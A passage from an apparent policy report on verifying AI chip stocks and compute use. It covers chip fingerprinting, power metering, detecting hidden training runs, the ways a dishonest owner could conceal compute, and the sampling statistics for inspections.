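Power measurements are most useful together with a benchmark. A chip that matches an H100's speed while drawing 300 W is probably passing some of the work to another chip. An H100 slowed to the speed of an H20 would probably draw less power than a heavily loaded H20, but the owner could raise its draw to match by running unneeded calculations. Published experiments have mostly tested whether power traces can identify what a chip is doing, so how well the traces could identify its model is still uncertain.

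### Rounding errors and memory maps

Chips of different designs can give slightly different answers to the same problem. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so the order of the steps can change the result. *Hardware and Software Platform Inference* (Zhang, Foerster and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with rounding to whole numbers. Adding 100.4 and 0.4 gives 101, and adding 0.5 to that gives 102. Adding 0.4 and 0.5 first gives 1, and adding that to 100.4 gives 101.

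Zhang and colleagues trained a classifier on such differences in the output of a language model. They tested all 18 combinations of three Nvidia GPUs (the A100, A6000 and L40S), two 16-bit number formats and three software implementations. With 256 requests, the classifier identified the right combination 83.9% of the time, compared with 5.6% for guessing. It made no errors when the format was bfloat16, so a verifier should choose the format with care.

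The method failed to separate two GPUs of the same generation, the RTX 8000 and RTX 2080 Ti. The H20, H100 and H200 also share a generation, so rounding errors may not separate them either, and a cheat would be likely to pass one of them off as another.

Software also affects a chip's output. *Same Seed, Different Top Prediction* (2026) describes runs of AlphaFold 3, which predicts protein shapes, on several kinds of chips. Moving from an A100 to an H100 changed the top-ranked prediction in 20.7% of cases. Recompiling the program on the same H100 accounted for almost half of that. A verifier who wants to compare rounding errors must therefore keep every detail of the software the same.

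Alpay and Alpay use timing instead. A GPU contains many processing blocks, and some of them are closer than others to a given part of its memory. Their program measures how long each block takes to read from 64 places spread across the memory, then looks for groups of blocks with similar delays:

- A V100, an older Nvidia chip, showed no division.
- An H200 split into two groups of 66 blocks, with an extra delay of 31 clock cycles for reads across the divide.
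- A B200 split into two groups of 74, one for each of its two dies, with an extra delay of 30 cycles.

The signal is clear, as the extra delay on the B200 was 342 times the variation they measured on a busy RTX 5090. However, they tested only one chip of each of these models and did not include an H100 or H20. Their program also puts the results in a certificate protected by a cryptographic hash, which can show that nobody changed the numbers afterwards but not that the declared chip produced them.

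This weakness matters most when an owner declares a strong chip as a weak one. An H100 can do the work of an H20 in 15% of the time, which leaves a lot of spare time to emulate the H20's rounding or add suitable delays. An owner who declares a weak chip as a strong one has no such spare time.

### Recognizing the individual chip

A verifier can make such imitation harder by identifying the individual chip and looking up its model. Manufacturing leaves small physical differences even between chips of the same model, and these can serve as a fingerprint.

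Alpay and Başaran (2026), in *Non-Uniform L2 Cache Latency Across the Streaming Multiprocessors of an NVIDIA L40*, measured two L40s. The chips had almost the same average memory delay (277.5 and 277.8 clock cycles), but the pattern of delays across their processing blocks differed, and a classifier always told the two chips apart. The patterns did not change during an hour of full use.

Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, tested more chips, using 24 rented H200s. Their program makes a GPU's processing blocks race to increase a shared counter, and the order in which they reach it depends on the chip. The verifier supplies a random number, called a seed, that changes the conditions of the race, so an owner cannot reuse an old answer. They ran the program ten times on each chip with each of two seeds, for 480 runs. A single run identified the right chip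 98.8% of the time, and the better of two runs did so every time.

In their scheme, someone records each chip's fingerprints before sale. If the record also includes the chip's model, it helps detect chips declared as either a weaker or a stronger model. An H100 disguised as an H20 would have to reproduce a particular H20's fingerprints, so running slowly would not be enough.

Each run lasts about 2.9 seconds, and the verifier needs a stock of unused seeds. Recording eight runs for each of 100 seeds, as in the experiment's registration phase, would take the factory about 39 minutes per chip. The millions of chips already in use have no such record, so inspectors would first have to establish these chips' models in some other way.

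Twenty-four chips are also a small sample. Finding the right match among millions would be harder, although an inspector who knows which serial number to expect needs only one comparison. Tee and Happel have yet to establish whether the fingerprints survive transport and changes of temperature, or whether an owner with good equipment could simulate them. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Çankaya would not rely solely on fingerprints, seals or signing keys to defend against counterfeits, and adds guards and random physical inspections.

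### Labels, boards and packages

In December 2025, the US Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* described an alleged case of relabelling. According to the criminal complaint, people working for Fanyue Gong, the owner of a New York technology company, removed Nvidia's labels from GPUs in several US warehouses and replaced them with labels for "SANDKYAN", a nonexistent company. The export papers allegedly described the goods as generic computer parts.

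These were allegations when the department announced them. In a related part of the case, Texas businessman Alan Hao Hsu and his company had already pleaded guilty to smuggling and unlawful export. Hsu and others had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s, using papers that misstated what the goods were and who would receive them.

Anyone who switched on one of these GPUs could have found that its new sticker was false. But an owner could use the same trick to declare a powerful accelerator as another kind of computer part, which would keep it out of the sample unless inspectors also checked other parts.

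An inspector who opens the package can see whether it holds one large die or two, which distinguishes an H100 from a B200 no matter how slowly the owner runs the chip. An X-ray can show how many stacks of memory surround the die. But TweakTown's *NVIDIA's tweaked H20 AI GPU enters mass production in Q2 2024* (2024) describes the H20 as a cut-down H100, and manufacturers often make such products by disabling parts of a finished die. If the H20 is made this way, the two models could look alike even under a microscope, and the verifier would need the manufacturer's record of which die became which product.

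Checking a chip against its design files is not yet a practical alternative. According to Baker and colleagues, determining whether a scanned chip layout matches the code that describes the design is an open research problem. The verifier therefore has to compare the chip with a trusted reference chip.

### Custom chips and sealed reference samples

Verifiers can buy Nvidia chips from many sellers and measure them in their own laboratories. Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips are harder to obtain because the companies that design them also own most of them. Outsiders may be getting more access. Epoch AI reported that Anthropic planned to buy many TPUs in 2026.

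Zhang and colleagues argue that anyone can rent every known kind of hardware suitable for serving models, and they extended their tests to devices from AMD and Amazon. Rented chips are enough for a customer checking whether a cloud company has substituted a cheaper chip. They provide weaker evidence when the company under inspection is the only one renting them out, because it could configure them to match a false declaration.

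A company that designs its own chips can also declare the right model name with the wrong performance. Suppose it declares a peak performance 1% below the true one. In a stock of 2 million H100e, roughly what Broadcom shipped to Google in one quarter of 2026, this would hide about 20,000 H100e, five times an M of 4,000. No chip would stand out, and a larger sample would not help, because every chip would differ from the declaration by the same amount. One sufficiently accurate measurement of a single chip would reveal the error.

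Sealed reference samples could provide that measurement. Inspectors would pick a few chips at random as the chips left the packaging plant, before anyone knew which ones would become references. A laboratory guarded by both sides would run some of them at full speed and record their arithmetic, memory and power use, along with any rounding errors. It would take others apart and keep the rest under seal in case of a dispute. Inspectors could then bring a chip from a data centre to the laboratory and compare it with the references.

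New samples would also have to come from later production batches, because a manufacturer could first send chips that match the declaration and change the product afterwards. The owner could also hide a fast mode that only a secret command switches on. The reference chips and the installed ones would then match, but tests would understate the speed of both. Measuring the die and counting its arithmetic units would give an upper bound on its speed, but designers of custom chips may see that as giving their trade secrets to a rival.

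## Understated performance and use

In a bias defect on a chip inventory, every chip is in its slot and is the declared model, but the owner leaves a small share of the chips' work unreported. For a large owner, that share is a lot of computing. At 40% utilization, 100,000 H100s perform about 1.25 × 10²⁷ FLOP a year. An owner who reports 2% less than that hides about 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is two and a half times the EU AI Act's training-compute threshold and slightly more than the estimate for GPT-4.

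An owner who hides 2% of the work of each of 100,000 H100s for a year hides as much work as 2,000 H100s do in that year. If the owner had removed 2,000 chips instead, an inspector who checked 150 randomly chosen slots would have a 95% chance of finding at least one empty. With every chip in place, an inspector could examine all 100,000 and still miss the hidden work.

### Hidden capacity and hidden work

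An owner can understate either what the chips can do or what they did. Capacity is open to dispute because owners often have good reasons to slow their chips down. *Green 500* (Richart, Paolini and colleagues, 2026) reports tests on Kuma, a cluster of H100s at the Swiss university EPFL. Capping each chip at 500 W instead of the usual 700 W reduced the cluster's speed on a standard benchmark by 2.4% and its power draw by 23%. In a later round of tests, a 450 W cap reduced the speed by 11%.

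An owner could declare the 500 W cap without applying it. On Kuma's figures, this would give the owner 2.5% more computing than declared, or 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP a year in the example. But the cluster would also draw 29% more power, which would be visible in its electricity use. A false 450 W cap would give 12% more computing than declared and raise the power draw by 41%. The verifier needs frequent meter readings to detect either false cap, because a monthly total can look right if the chips run faster than declared for half the month and sit idle for the rest. These ratios may differ for AI work, since the benchmark keeps chips close to their maximum power.

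Speed tests can help to establish a chip's model, but they are little use against a false cap because the owner can apply the cap for the test and lift it afterwards. It is simpler to ignore declared limits and count every H100 at its full rated speed. A false cap then hides no capacity, leaving the question of how much work the chips did.

An owner can understate that work by reporting too few busy hours, or by reporting the right hours but too little work in each. A chip at 40% utilization may be busy around the clock but spend much of that time waiting for data from its memory or from other chips. In the example, the owner reports 39.2% utilization instead of 40%, and a log of busy hours would look the same in both cases.

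### Why checking more chips does not help

When an owner slightly understates every chip, even a sample of one contains a falsified item, so the selection probability is 100% and detection depends entirely on identification. The verifier has to decide whether a 2% gap between the declared and measured work is real or a measurement error.

Measurement errors come in two parts. Random error differs from one measurement to the next, so it tends to cancel out in an average. Systematic error is the same in every measurement that shares an instrument or a method, as with a meter that always reads 1% low. If σ_R and σ_S are the standard deviations of the two parts, the average over n chips has a standard deviation of

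σ = √(σ_R²/n + σ_S²).

Only the random part shrinks as n grows. For a false alarm probability of 1%, the verifier sets the alarm at 2.33σ. A real understatement has to lie another 1.28σ beyond that point to set off the alarm 90% of the time, so the smallest detectable understatement is about 3.6σ. With an assumed random error of 5% and a systematic error of 1%, the example gives:

| Chips measured | Standard deviation of the average | Smallest detectable understatement | Hidden FLOP a year |
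|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.1% | 18% | 2.3 × 10²⁶ |
| 25 | 1.4% | 5.1% | 6.4 × 10²⁵ |
| 100 | 1.1% | 4.0% | 5.0 × 10²⁵ |
| 1,000 | 1.0% | 3.7% | 4.6 × 10²⁵ |
| 100,000 | 1.0% | 3.6% | 4.5 × 10²⁵ |

Nearly all of the improvement comes from the first hundred chips. Even a verifier who measured all 100,000 would detect the 2% understatement only about 37% of the time. To detect 10²⁵ hidden FLOP with 90% probability, the verifier would have to reduce the systematic error to about 0.22%.

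Systematic error averages out over independent calibrations. Suppose the verifier recalibrates its instruments every month against a different standard, and the twelve errors are independent. The error in the annual total then falls from 1% to 0.29%, and the smallest detectable understatement falls to about 1%, or 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Recalibration does not reduce errors in the method itself, such as a wrong estimate of how much energy a calculation takes, because the same error recurs every month.

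### Operator–inspector differences

Nuclear inspectors look for small, widespread falsifications by comparing pairs of figures, the operator's declaration O and the inspector's measurement I for the same item. Burr, Krieger and colleagues (2016), in *The impact of metrology study sample size on uncertainty in IAEA safeguards*, describe two tests. One looks at each pair separately and raises an alarm if the difference exceeds about three standard deviations. The other scales up the average difference to the whole stratum:

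D = N × average of (O − I).

D can reveal a pattern of small differences, each too small to trigger the single-item test. According to Burr and colleagues, this makes D the better test in some cases where many items are false, as in a bias defect. Extra measurements do not change D's systematic error.

One of their simulations has 200 items of 1 kg each. The inspector's instrument has a random error of 5% and a systematic error of 0.5%, and the operator's measurements are more accurate. Measuring 22 items is enough for a 95% chance of detecting a loss of 8 kg, with a 5% false alarm rate. Their formula implies that measuring every item in a store of 500 would not be enough, because the systematic error grows with the total mass while the loss to be detected stays at 8 kg.

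Large data centres have the same problem. If M is 10²⁵ FLOP a year and the systematic error is 1%, a verifier can reach 90% detection only for stocks of up to about 22,000 H100s at 40% utilization.

The inspectors also need to know how large their errors are, which they estimate from the differences found in earlier inspections. Burr and colleagues found that two earlier inspection periods with two pairs of measurements each were too few to make this estimate. In the IAEA's experience, the total error of inspectors' measurements sometimes exceeds 20%, so assuming 1% for a new kind of measurement on chips is optimistic.

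An owner could also exploit this way of learning about errors. Understating performance or use by 2% from the first day produces a constant gap between declarations and measurements, just as a badly calibrated meter would. If the verifier then adjusts the meter to fit the declarations, the adjustment hides the understatement. The verifier therefore has to calibrate the meter using chips and programs under its own control.

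### Variation among chips of one model

Chips of the same model do not all run at the same speed, because manufacturing leaves small differences between them and each chip slows down when it gets too hot or reaches its power limit. In *PRISM*, Golden, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) timed identical matrix multiplications on more than 20,000 Nvidia GPUs in Meta's data centres. Depending on the calculation and the type of GPU, times varied by 1.6% to 14% between GPUs, and by 1% to 6.5% over a thousand repeats on one GPU.

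Golden and colleagues found average clock speeds between about 945 and 1,980 MHz among 286,212 H100s at full load. The fastest of these chips could therefore do about twice as much work in an hour as the slowest, so busy hours are a poor measure of work.

Much of the variation is permanent. *PAL* (2024), which is about scheduling jobs around slow GPUs, draws on measurements of five clusters with between 400 and 27,000 identical GPUs, in which slow GPUs stayed slow. In the servers studied in *GEM* (2026), which GPUs were fastest and slowest did not change with load. *Architectural Trade-offs in the Energy-Efficient Era* (2026) reports that measurements on a single power-capped H100 or H200 varied by less than 5%, but differed notably between GPUs. According to *AI Benchmark Democratization and Carpentry* (2025), the variation is getting worse as transistors shrink.

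A verifier should therefore time many chips rather than one chip many times. A thousand runs on one chip measure that chip precisely but estimate the stock's average poorly. If results vary between chips with a standard deviation of 5%, averaging a single run on each of 100 randomly chosen chips estimates the stock's average with a standard error of 0.5%.

Random selection matters most for the reference chips. If the owner supplied reference chips that were 3% slower than average, the verifier would allow 3% too much time for all the declared work, and the owner could use that time for undeclared work. The tests also have to last long enough for the chips to warm up. At EPFL, some servers performed normally at first but slowed down after two or three consecutive benchmark runs. Richart and colleagues traced the fault to defective thermal pads, which carry heat away from the chips.

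### From electricity to operations

Chips contain counters that record energy use, but the owner controls the software that reports the readings, and the counters' accuracy is uncertain. Nvidia publishes no accuracy figure for the A100's energy counter, though it gives ±5% for the power readings of some much older models.

Electricity meters outside the chips are far more accurate. Parshall gives errors of 0.1% to 0.5% for common classes of billing meter. On the California Institute of Technology campus, two meters on either side of a transformer agreed to within about 0.02% of the load.

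Which equipment a meter covers can be less obvious. Richart and colleagues first measured Kuma's power use with the power units inside its racks, and a year later with meters on the electricity rails above them. At full power, the average reading was 6% higher the second time, partly because the rails also powered cooling fans and extra network equipment. A verifier who overlooked this difference would make a systematic error several times larger than the meter's own error.

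Even a perfect meter measures joules rather than operations, and the energy per operation varies a great deal. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured the energy per operation on Nvidia A100s. It varied by a factor of 13.5 with the precision of the numbers and by a factor of 1.9 with their values. The values matter because a transistor uses energy when it switches, and multiplying zeros switches few transistors.

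This gives a dishonest owner room to cheat even if the verifier knows that the declared work used 16-bit numbers:

1. Depending on the data, the declared work costs between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation, so the verifier has to accept energy use up to the higher figure.
2. The owner runs the declared work on data that cost only 1.10.
3. The owner spends the difference on hidden 8-bit operations, which can cost as little as 0.51 picojoules each.

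Idle power adds some slack, because an A100 that does no work can draw anything within a range of about 41 W. If h is the share of the chip's capacity that the declared work takes up, the hidden work as a share of capacity is at most

2.14h + 0.26.

The hidden work must also fit into the remaining time. An A100 does 8-bit arithmetic twice as fast as 16-bit, so this second limit is 2(1 − h). The lower of the two limits peaks at 1.16, when h = 0.42. The meter reading therefore cannot rule out 16% more hidden operations than the chip could perform doing only 16-bit work.

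That is an upper limit, which real schedules may never reach. But Kimpson and colleagues also ran an actual test on an A100 with a declared load of 21.6%. They hid 8-bit work equal to 41% of the chip's capacity, and total energy use stayed within the range of an honestly declared run.

Further knowledge narrows the gap. Each row of this table adds one condition to those above it:

| What the verifier knows or assumes | Largest hidden share of capacity |
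|---|---|
| The total energy, and that the declared work used 16-bit numbers | 1.16 |
| The energy cost of the declared work, from running it again at the same clock speed | 0.34 |
| Hidden work costs at least as much per operation as two tested pieces of a language model | 0.071 |
| The chip was working throughout, so its idle power cannot be that of a cold chip | 0.059 |

The 100,000 H100s in the example could perform 3.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP a year at their peak rate. Even 0.059 of that is 1.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, seven times the 2% understatement. The comparison is rough because Kimpson and colleagues tested single A100s and read the energy from the chips' own counters.

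The conditions are also hard to meet. A verifier who does not know the clock speed gains almost nothing from rerunning the work, and the hidden share stays close to 1. No method of observing the clock from outside is ready for use, although an antenna beside the rack might eventually work.

The hidden operations that use the least energy multiply zeros, so they compute nothing useful. But the meter can still miss a large amount of useful work. If the only added assumption is that hidden work uses as much energy as real language-model calculations, the same formula still leaves 22% of capacity for hidden work at 40% declared utilization, which is more than half as much work as the owner declared.

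### Telling training from inference

A verifier who cannot measure how much work the chips did may still be able to tell from their power draw what kind of work it was. When thousands of chips train one model together, they alternate about once a second between calculating and exchanging results, which takes less power. Inference has no such shared rhythm. Scher and Thiergart cite the training of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, during which the data centre's power draw fluctuated by tens of megawatts. They expect that an operator could disguise the largest jumps at little cost, for instance by adding servers to a job gradually.

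Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, developed a method that detects training by following the rhythm in a site's power readings, even when that rhythm speeds up or slows down. In simulations where the operator did not try to hide the training, the method detected it in at least 96% of five-minute recordings, with a false alarm rate of 1%. They have not yet tested the method on a real data centre.

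The method needs at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. With one-second averages, it recognizes only about a third of the recordings. EPFL's rail meters, which delivered one-second averages, would have been too slow. The smart meters at most US businesses are slower still, recording every 15 minutes or every hour.

Instruments closer to the chips have reached similar accuracy. Kimpson and colleagues cite 97% for a current probe on a GPU's power cables and 98.2% for on-chip counters, though the counters' accuracy falls to between 43% and 87% when the operator disguises the hardest workloads.

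The best disguise found for a whole site was to vary the amount of work between one exchange of results and the next. It hid training in up to 73% of five-minute recordings, though a full day of monitoring still exposed 87% of the runs with a false alarm rate of 0.1%. In small experiments, a model trained this way needed 93% more compute to reach the same quality. If that held for large models, an owner who used 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP for hidden training would get a model only as good as one trained normally with about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

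These results concern large training runs. In the simulations, the main training run normally accounted for 90% of the AI load at its peak, and the smallest share tested was 20%. The honest load used to set the alarm already included four small training runs of 1.25% each, so a hidden run using 2% of the site's power would probably go undetected. Inference requests that arrive at regular intervals can cause false alarms because they can produce the same pattern as training. An owner with a large enough battery between the chips and the meter could also smooth out the pattern, unless the verifier moved the meter between the battery and the chips.

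### Network taps, memory checks and repeated work

Power readings give little evidence of which model a chip was running. Çankaya proposes collecting that evidence with network taps, simple devices that copy the data passing through a cable. The owner keeps the copies, and the verifier receives only a signed cryptographic hash of each, which would reveal any later change. The verifier later picks some records at random, and the owner must bring the originals into a sealed computing room, where trusted equipment repeats the work and compares the results. The verifier learns only whether they match.

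Çankaya wants the records to cover every pass of data through a model, and hopes to keep the cost below 10% of the cost of the monitored hardware, ideally below 1%. The design is a working draft and gives no measured error rates for the taps or the comparison.

Repeating work is a good way to expose false records. If 2% of the recorded jobs did not happen as described, repeating 149 random ones gives a 95% chance of catching at least one false record, as long as rounding differences between chips don't obscure the mismatch. But an owner who wants to hide a job would leave it out of the records, and repeating the recorded jobs won't reveal it. A network tap between servers may also miss it, since a job that runs inside one server may send almost nothing over the network.

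To find omissions, the verifier can use the compute accounting that Baker and colleagues suggest. If the recorded jobs should have taken 600 hours but the chip was busy for 650, 50 hours are unexplained. The main weakness of this check is the 600-hour estimate. Kimpson and colleagues found that three further A100s used within 2–3% of the energy the first one used for the same calculations, but running times can differ by more.

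The owner can also bias the estimate. Suppose the owner submits a slow version of a program for the records but runs a version that gives the same answers 5% faster. The verifier repeats the slow version, finds that the times match, and does not detect the spare 5%. Because this error is systematic, averaging over more jobs does not reduce it. Recording exactly when each result passes through a tap would help, because results would arrive sooner than the slow program could produce them.

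Memory checks rely on the fact that a hidden model needs memory, and a chip whose memory is full of declared data has no room for one. The verifier could use the timing test of Monfared and colleagues to check that the data is there. If an owner uses a chip for hidden work 2% of the time, a check can detect that work only while it is happening, so the verifier would need about 149 checks at unpredictable moments to have a 95% chance of catching it at least once. The checks could be spread over many chips. Each one uses memory and time that the owner would rather spend on paying work, which limits how often a verifier could demand one.

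### Accounting for a whole site

Researchers disagree about how tightly a verifier can limit hidden computing in a declared data centre. Parshall suggests that combining metering on the grid with metering inside the site could set tight bounds, but leaves the calculation to future work. Kimpson and colleagues conclude that power alone constrains hidden work only weakly, and they consider it an open question whether their analysis extends from one chip to a whole site.

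Both views can be right because they concern different ways of hiding computation. If an owner powers unlisted chips from the site's supply, their electricity use appears as a difference between the site's main meter and the meters on its declared equipment. By Parshall's figures, a site with 100,000 H100s draws about 160 MW including cooling, so a metering error of 0.1% to 0.5% could hide only 100 to 500 H100s. But if the listed chips do extra work with energy that the verifier has already attributed to declared work, the meters still agree and the comparison does not reveal the extra work.

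Çankaya also objects to totals because the total FLOP of a training run, or the split between training and inference, is weak evidence of whether an owner obeys rules on which models may run and for what purpose. The objection is sound for such rules but much weaker for a cap on the amount of training, because the cap limits the total itself, and showing that each job in a file is correct does not show that the file is complete.

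For bias defects, the case for starting with the whole site is strong. A site meter measures all the chips together, so the owner gains nothing by moving hidden work away from the chips that inspectors have picked. If the differences between chips are independent, they almost cancel out, and even a 14% spread shrinks to 0.04% in the average of 100,000 chips. By contrast, a check of one chip in the earlier table could not reliably detect an understatement below 18%. However, the site total still contains all the systematic error and does not show where in the building the hidden work took place.

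Item checks can fill some of that gap, since an owner who hides 2% of a site's work has to put it somewhere:

- If all the chips train a hidden model for half an hour a day, that model is the site's main load for half an hour, and its rhythm should show up in the power readings.
- If 2,000 chips do nothing but hidden work, they barely affect the site's power readings, but a check on what 150 random chips are doing has a 95% chance of including one of them.
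- If every chip gives up 2% of its time in short bursts throughout the day, neither method works well. The owner then has to load the hidden model again for each burst, or leave it in memory, where a memory check could find it.

The third arrangement is the best for hiding, though it is probably also the worst for training. No one seems to have measured how much efficiency it would lose, so it is hard to say how worried a verifier should be.

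A verifier can also limit the capacity available for hidden work instead of measuring that work. In the formula of Kimpson and colleagues, the hidden share falls to zero when the declared work takes up the whole chip. An agreement could therefore require owners to run declared work on as few chips as possible, at close to full speed, and to switch off the rest under continuous checks, as in the regime that Koopmanschap and Barten describe. Owners would dislike this because they keep spare chips for busy periods. Some hidden work would also remain possible, because even well-written AI programs spend part of their time waiting for data, and a hidden job could use some of the idle arithmetic capacity.

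## How many chips must be checked

Suppose an owner lists 100,000 H100s, and a verifier wants a 90% chance of finding at least one falsified chip. Each H100 counts as one H100-equivalent (H100e), so x = 1. A diverter who removes whole chips has γ = 1 and must falsify D = M/(γx) = M of them. If M is 400 H100e, enough to complete a run of 10²⁵ FLOP in two years, the IAEA's formula gives

n = 100,000 × (1 − 0.1^(1/400)) = 100,000 × 0.00574 = 574 checks.

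The next table repeats the calculation for the smallest threshold in any treaty proposal (16 H100e) and for two-year runs of 10²⁶ and 10²⁷ FLOP (4,000 and 40,000 H100e). The larger stock is the world total, which Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put at more than 15 million H100e in January 2026. For simplicity, the calculation treats it as 15 million H100s on a single list.

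| M (H100e) | Checks in a stock of 100,000 | Checks in a stock of 15 million | Share of the stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 13,404 | 2,010,536 | 13.4% |
| 400 | 574 | 86,099 | 0.57% |
| 4,000 | 58 | 8,633 | 0.058% |
| 40,000 | 6 | 864 | 0.0058% |

The formula is approximate, but in this table it exceeds the exact answer by only about one check.

### The ratio of M to the stock

Unless D is very small, 0.1^(1/D) is close to 1 − 2.3/D, so the sample size is roughly

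n ≈ 2.3 × N/D.

For whole H100s, D equals M, and the result depends on the ratio of M to N. Finding one of 60,000 missing chips in a stock of 15 million takes 576 checks, almost the same number as finding one of 400 in a stock of 100,000. If the stock grows tenfold and M stays the same, the verifier needs ten times as many checks.

The verifier must check more chips as the stock grows, because it is looking for a fixed number of chips that become a smaller share of the total. An opinion poll estimates a share of the population, so a thousand interviews work about as well for a large country as for a small one.

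The factor of 2.3 applies to a 90% chance of detection. It is 0.22 for 20%, 0.69 for 50%, 3.0 for 95% and 4.6 for 99%. If 400 of 100,000 chips are missing, those four targets require 56, 174, 747 and 1,145 checks respectively. Raising the target from 90% to 99% doubles the number of checks.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* argues that random audits of a chip register would probably be enough, because a data centre that can train a frontier model needs a lot of chips. The table supports this for an M of 4,000 or more, where 58 checks are enough for an owner with 100,000 chips, but not for an M of 16, where inspectors would have to examine more than one chip in eight.

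CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, estimates that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. If 140,000 chips were missing from a stock of 15 million, 247 random checks would have a 90% chance of including at least one of them. If 10,000 were missing, it would take 3,454 checks. Inspectors could check that many chips, but they have no complete list of the world's chips to draw from and no right to examine the ones they draw.

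### Dividing the sample among three checks

The 574 checks are for a diverter who takes everything from each falsified chip. Smaller defects need smaller samples:

| Taken from each chip | Chips to falsify for M = 400 | Checks for 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (γ = 1) | 400 | 574 |
| Half (γ = 0.5) | 800 | 288 |
| 2% (γ = 0.02) | 20,000 | 12 |

The verifier doesn't have to add these numbers together, because a precise measurement also reveals an empty slot. It can draw 574 chips at random, measure 12 precisely, run a speed test on another 276 and give the remaining 286 a quick check. The IAEA calls this a nested plan, and it keeps the number of precise measurements as low as possible. The owner must not know in advance which chips will get which check.

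A plan based on these three sizes of defect leaves gaps between them. If the speed test has an error of 5%, it reliably detects only defects of 20% or more under the IAEA's cautious rule of four standard deviations. A diverter could then take 19% from each of 2,106 chips. The quick check and the speed test would both miss this, and the 12 precise measurements would have only a 22% chance of including one of those chips.

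To close the gap, the verifier must base the number of precise measurements on the largest defect that the speed test can miss. That defect is just under 20%, which would require falsifying at least 2,000 chips, so the verifier needs 116 precise measurements instead of 12. The total stays at 574 checks, but more of them are expensive precise measurements.

A similar gap exists between the quick check and the speed test. If the quick check shows only that a slot holds a working chip, an owner can replace 471 H100s with H20s, which have 85% less arithmetic performance. The 288 more demanding checks would have a 74% chance of including an H20. The verifier could increase the more demanding checks to 488 or add attestation to the quick check. A chip's signed reply also reveals its model if the owner has not extracted a key.

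The verifier can sometimes skip the precise measurements. Taking 2% from every chip in a stock of 100,000 yields only 2,000 H100e, so a 2% defect cannot reach an M of 4,000. Defects below 4% do not matter at that M, and defects below 40% do not matter at an M of 40,000. At an M of 400, small defects matter, and the precise measurements are worth making only if they can detect a 2% shortfall, which is very difficult when the shortfall comes from hidden use.

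### Checks that miss some falsified chips

So far, every check has recognized any falsified chip of the size it was meant to find. If the identification probability is p, a given falsified chip goes undiscovered with probability 1 − p × n/N. Setting the chance that all D escape equal to β gives

n = (N/p) × (1 − β^(1/D)).

The sample size is therefore the earlier one divided by p. For M = 400 and a stock of 100,000:

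| Identification probability p | Checks for 90% detection |
|---|---|
| 1 | 574 |
| 0.5 | 1,148 |
| 0.1 | 5,740 |
| 0.01 | 57,400 |
| 0.005 | More than the whole stock |

In the last row, even a check of all 100,000 chips would have only an 87% chance of exposing the diversion.

A check that misses half of the falsified chips is still cheaper overall than a perfect check if it costs less than half as much per chip. A second, independent check of the same quality on each chip would raise p to 0.75 and reduce the sample to 766 chips, but would require 1,532 checks instead of 1,148. The second check is worthwhile only if reaching a chip costs more than checking it.

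This arithmetic assumes that each check succeeds or fails independently, which is often unrealistic when the owner is trying to cheat. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the owner has found a way to defeat the check on every chip. The average p is still 0.5, but the chance of detection can't exceed 50%, however many chips the verifier examines. To raise it further, the verifier needs a different kind of check.

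With p close to zero, as for an inspector who reads only the labels on replica servers, no sample is large enough.

### Whole servers and scattered gaps

The 100,000 H100s would fill 12,500 servers with eight chips each. If a verifier draws servers instead of chips and checks all eight chips in each, the size of the sample depends on where the missing chips were:

- If the owner removes 400 chips as 50 whole servers, the verifier has to check 563 servers.
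- If the owner removes one chip from each of 400 servers, the verifier has to check only 72.

An owner could divert 400 chips by removing 50 complete eight-chip servers or by taking one chip from each of 400 servers. The verifier doesn't know which the owner has chosen and should plan for the first, because 50 affected servers are harder to find than 400. Removing complete servers is also more convenient for a smuggler, who can sell them or use them immediately.

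A random sample of individual chips avoids this problem, because checking 574 chips gives a 90% chance of detection wherever the gaps are. But it hardly reduces the number of servers to open, since those 574 chips would be in about 561 different servers.

The IAEA uses two-stage plans for items inside containers, such as fuel assemblies in baskets. For chips, a simple version is to choose 574 servers at random and check one random chip in each. This gives about a 90% chance of detection whether the gaps are scattered or the owner took whole servers. Checking the other seven chips in each chosen server makes detection almost certain if the gaps are scattered, but adds nothing if whole servers were taken. The extra checks are still worth doing if they take little effort once a server is open.

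Larger units make the worst case harder to detect. If the same chips came in racks of 72, an owner could remove 400 by emptying six racks, and the verifier would have to visit 443 of the 1,389 racks.

Clustering of missing chips by site matters most when inspectors limit their travel. Suppose the owner has 50 data centres with 2,000 chips each and removes 400 chips from one of them. If inspectors spread a sample of 574 chips evenly across all the sites, they check 11 or 12 at that data centre and have more than a 91% chance of finding at least one missing. If they save on travel by visiting only ten sites chosen at random, the chance is at most 20%, even if they check every chip there.

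Smugglers have good reason to concentrate diversion in this way. In 2023, IAPS, an AI policy think tank, examined a scheme in which smugglers set up real cloud companies outside China to buy servers. It guessed that each company would buy 8,000 chips a year and send 80% of them to China. The company would keep the rest running for actual customers, so a visiting inspector would see working equipment. An export enforcement expert told IAPS that such a scheme could go unnoticed for years.

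A random draw from the list of serial numbers would defeat this tactic easily. If 80% of the chips are gone, two checks have a 96% chance of including at least one missing chip. But someone has to visit the company, and the inspector rather than the company has to choose which chips to check.

### Mixed generations

Most large owners hold more than one chip model. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reports that Nvidia's newer B300 brought in most of the company's AI revenue in January 2026, while the H100's share had fallen below 10%. A diverter who wants M from a mixed stock will take the most powerful chips, because that means falsifying fewer chips.

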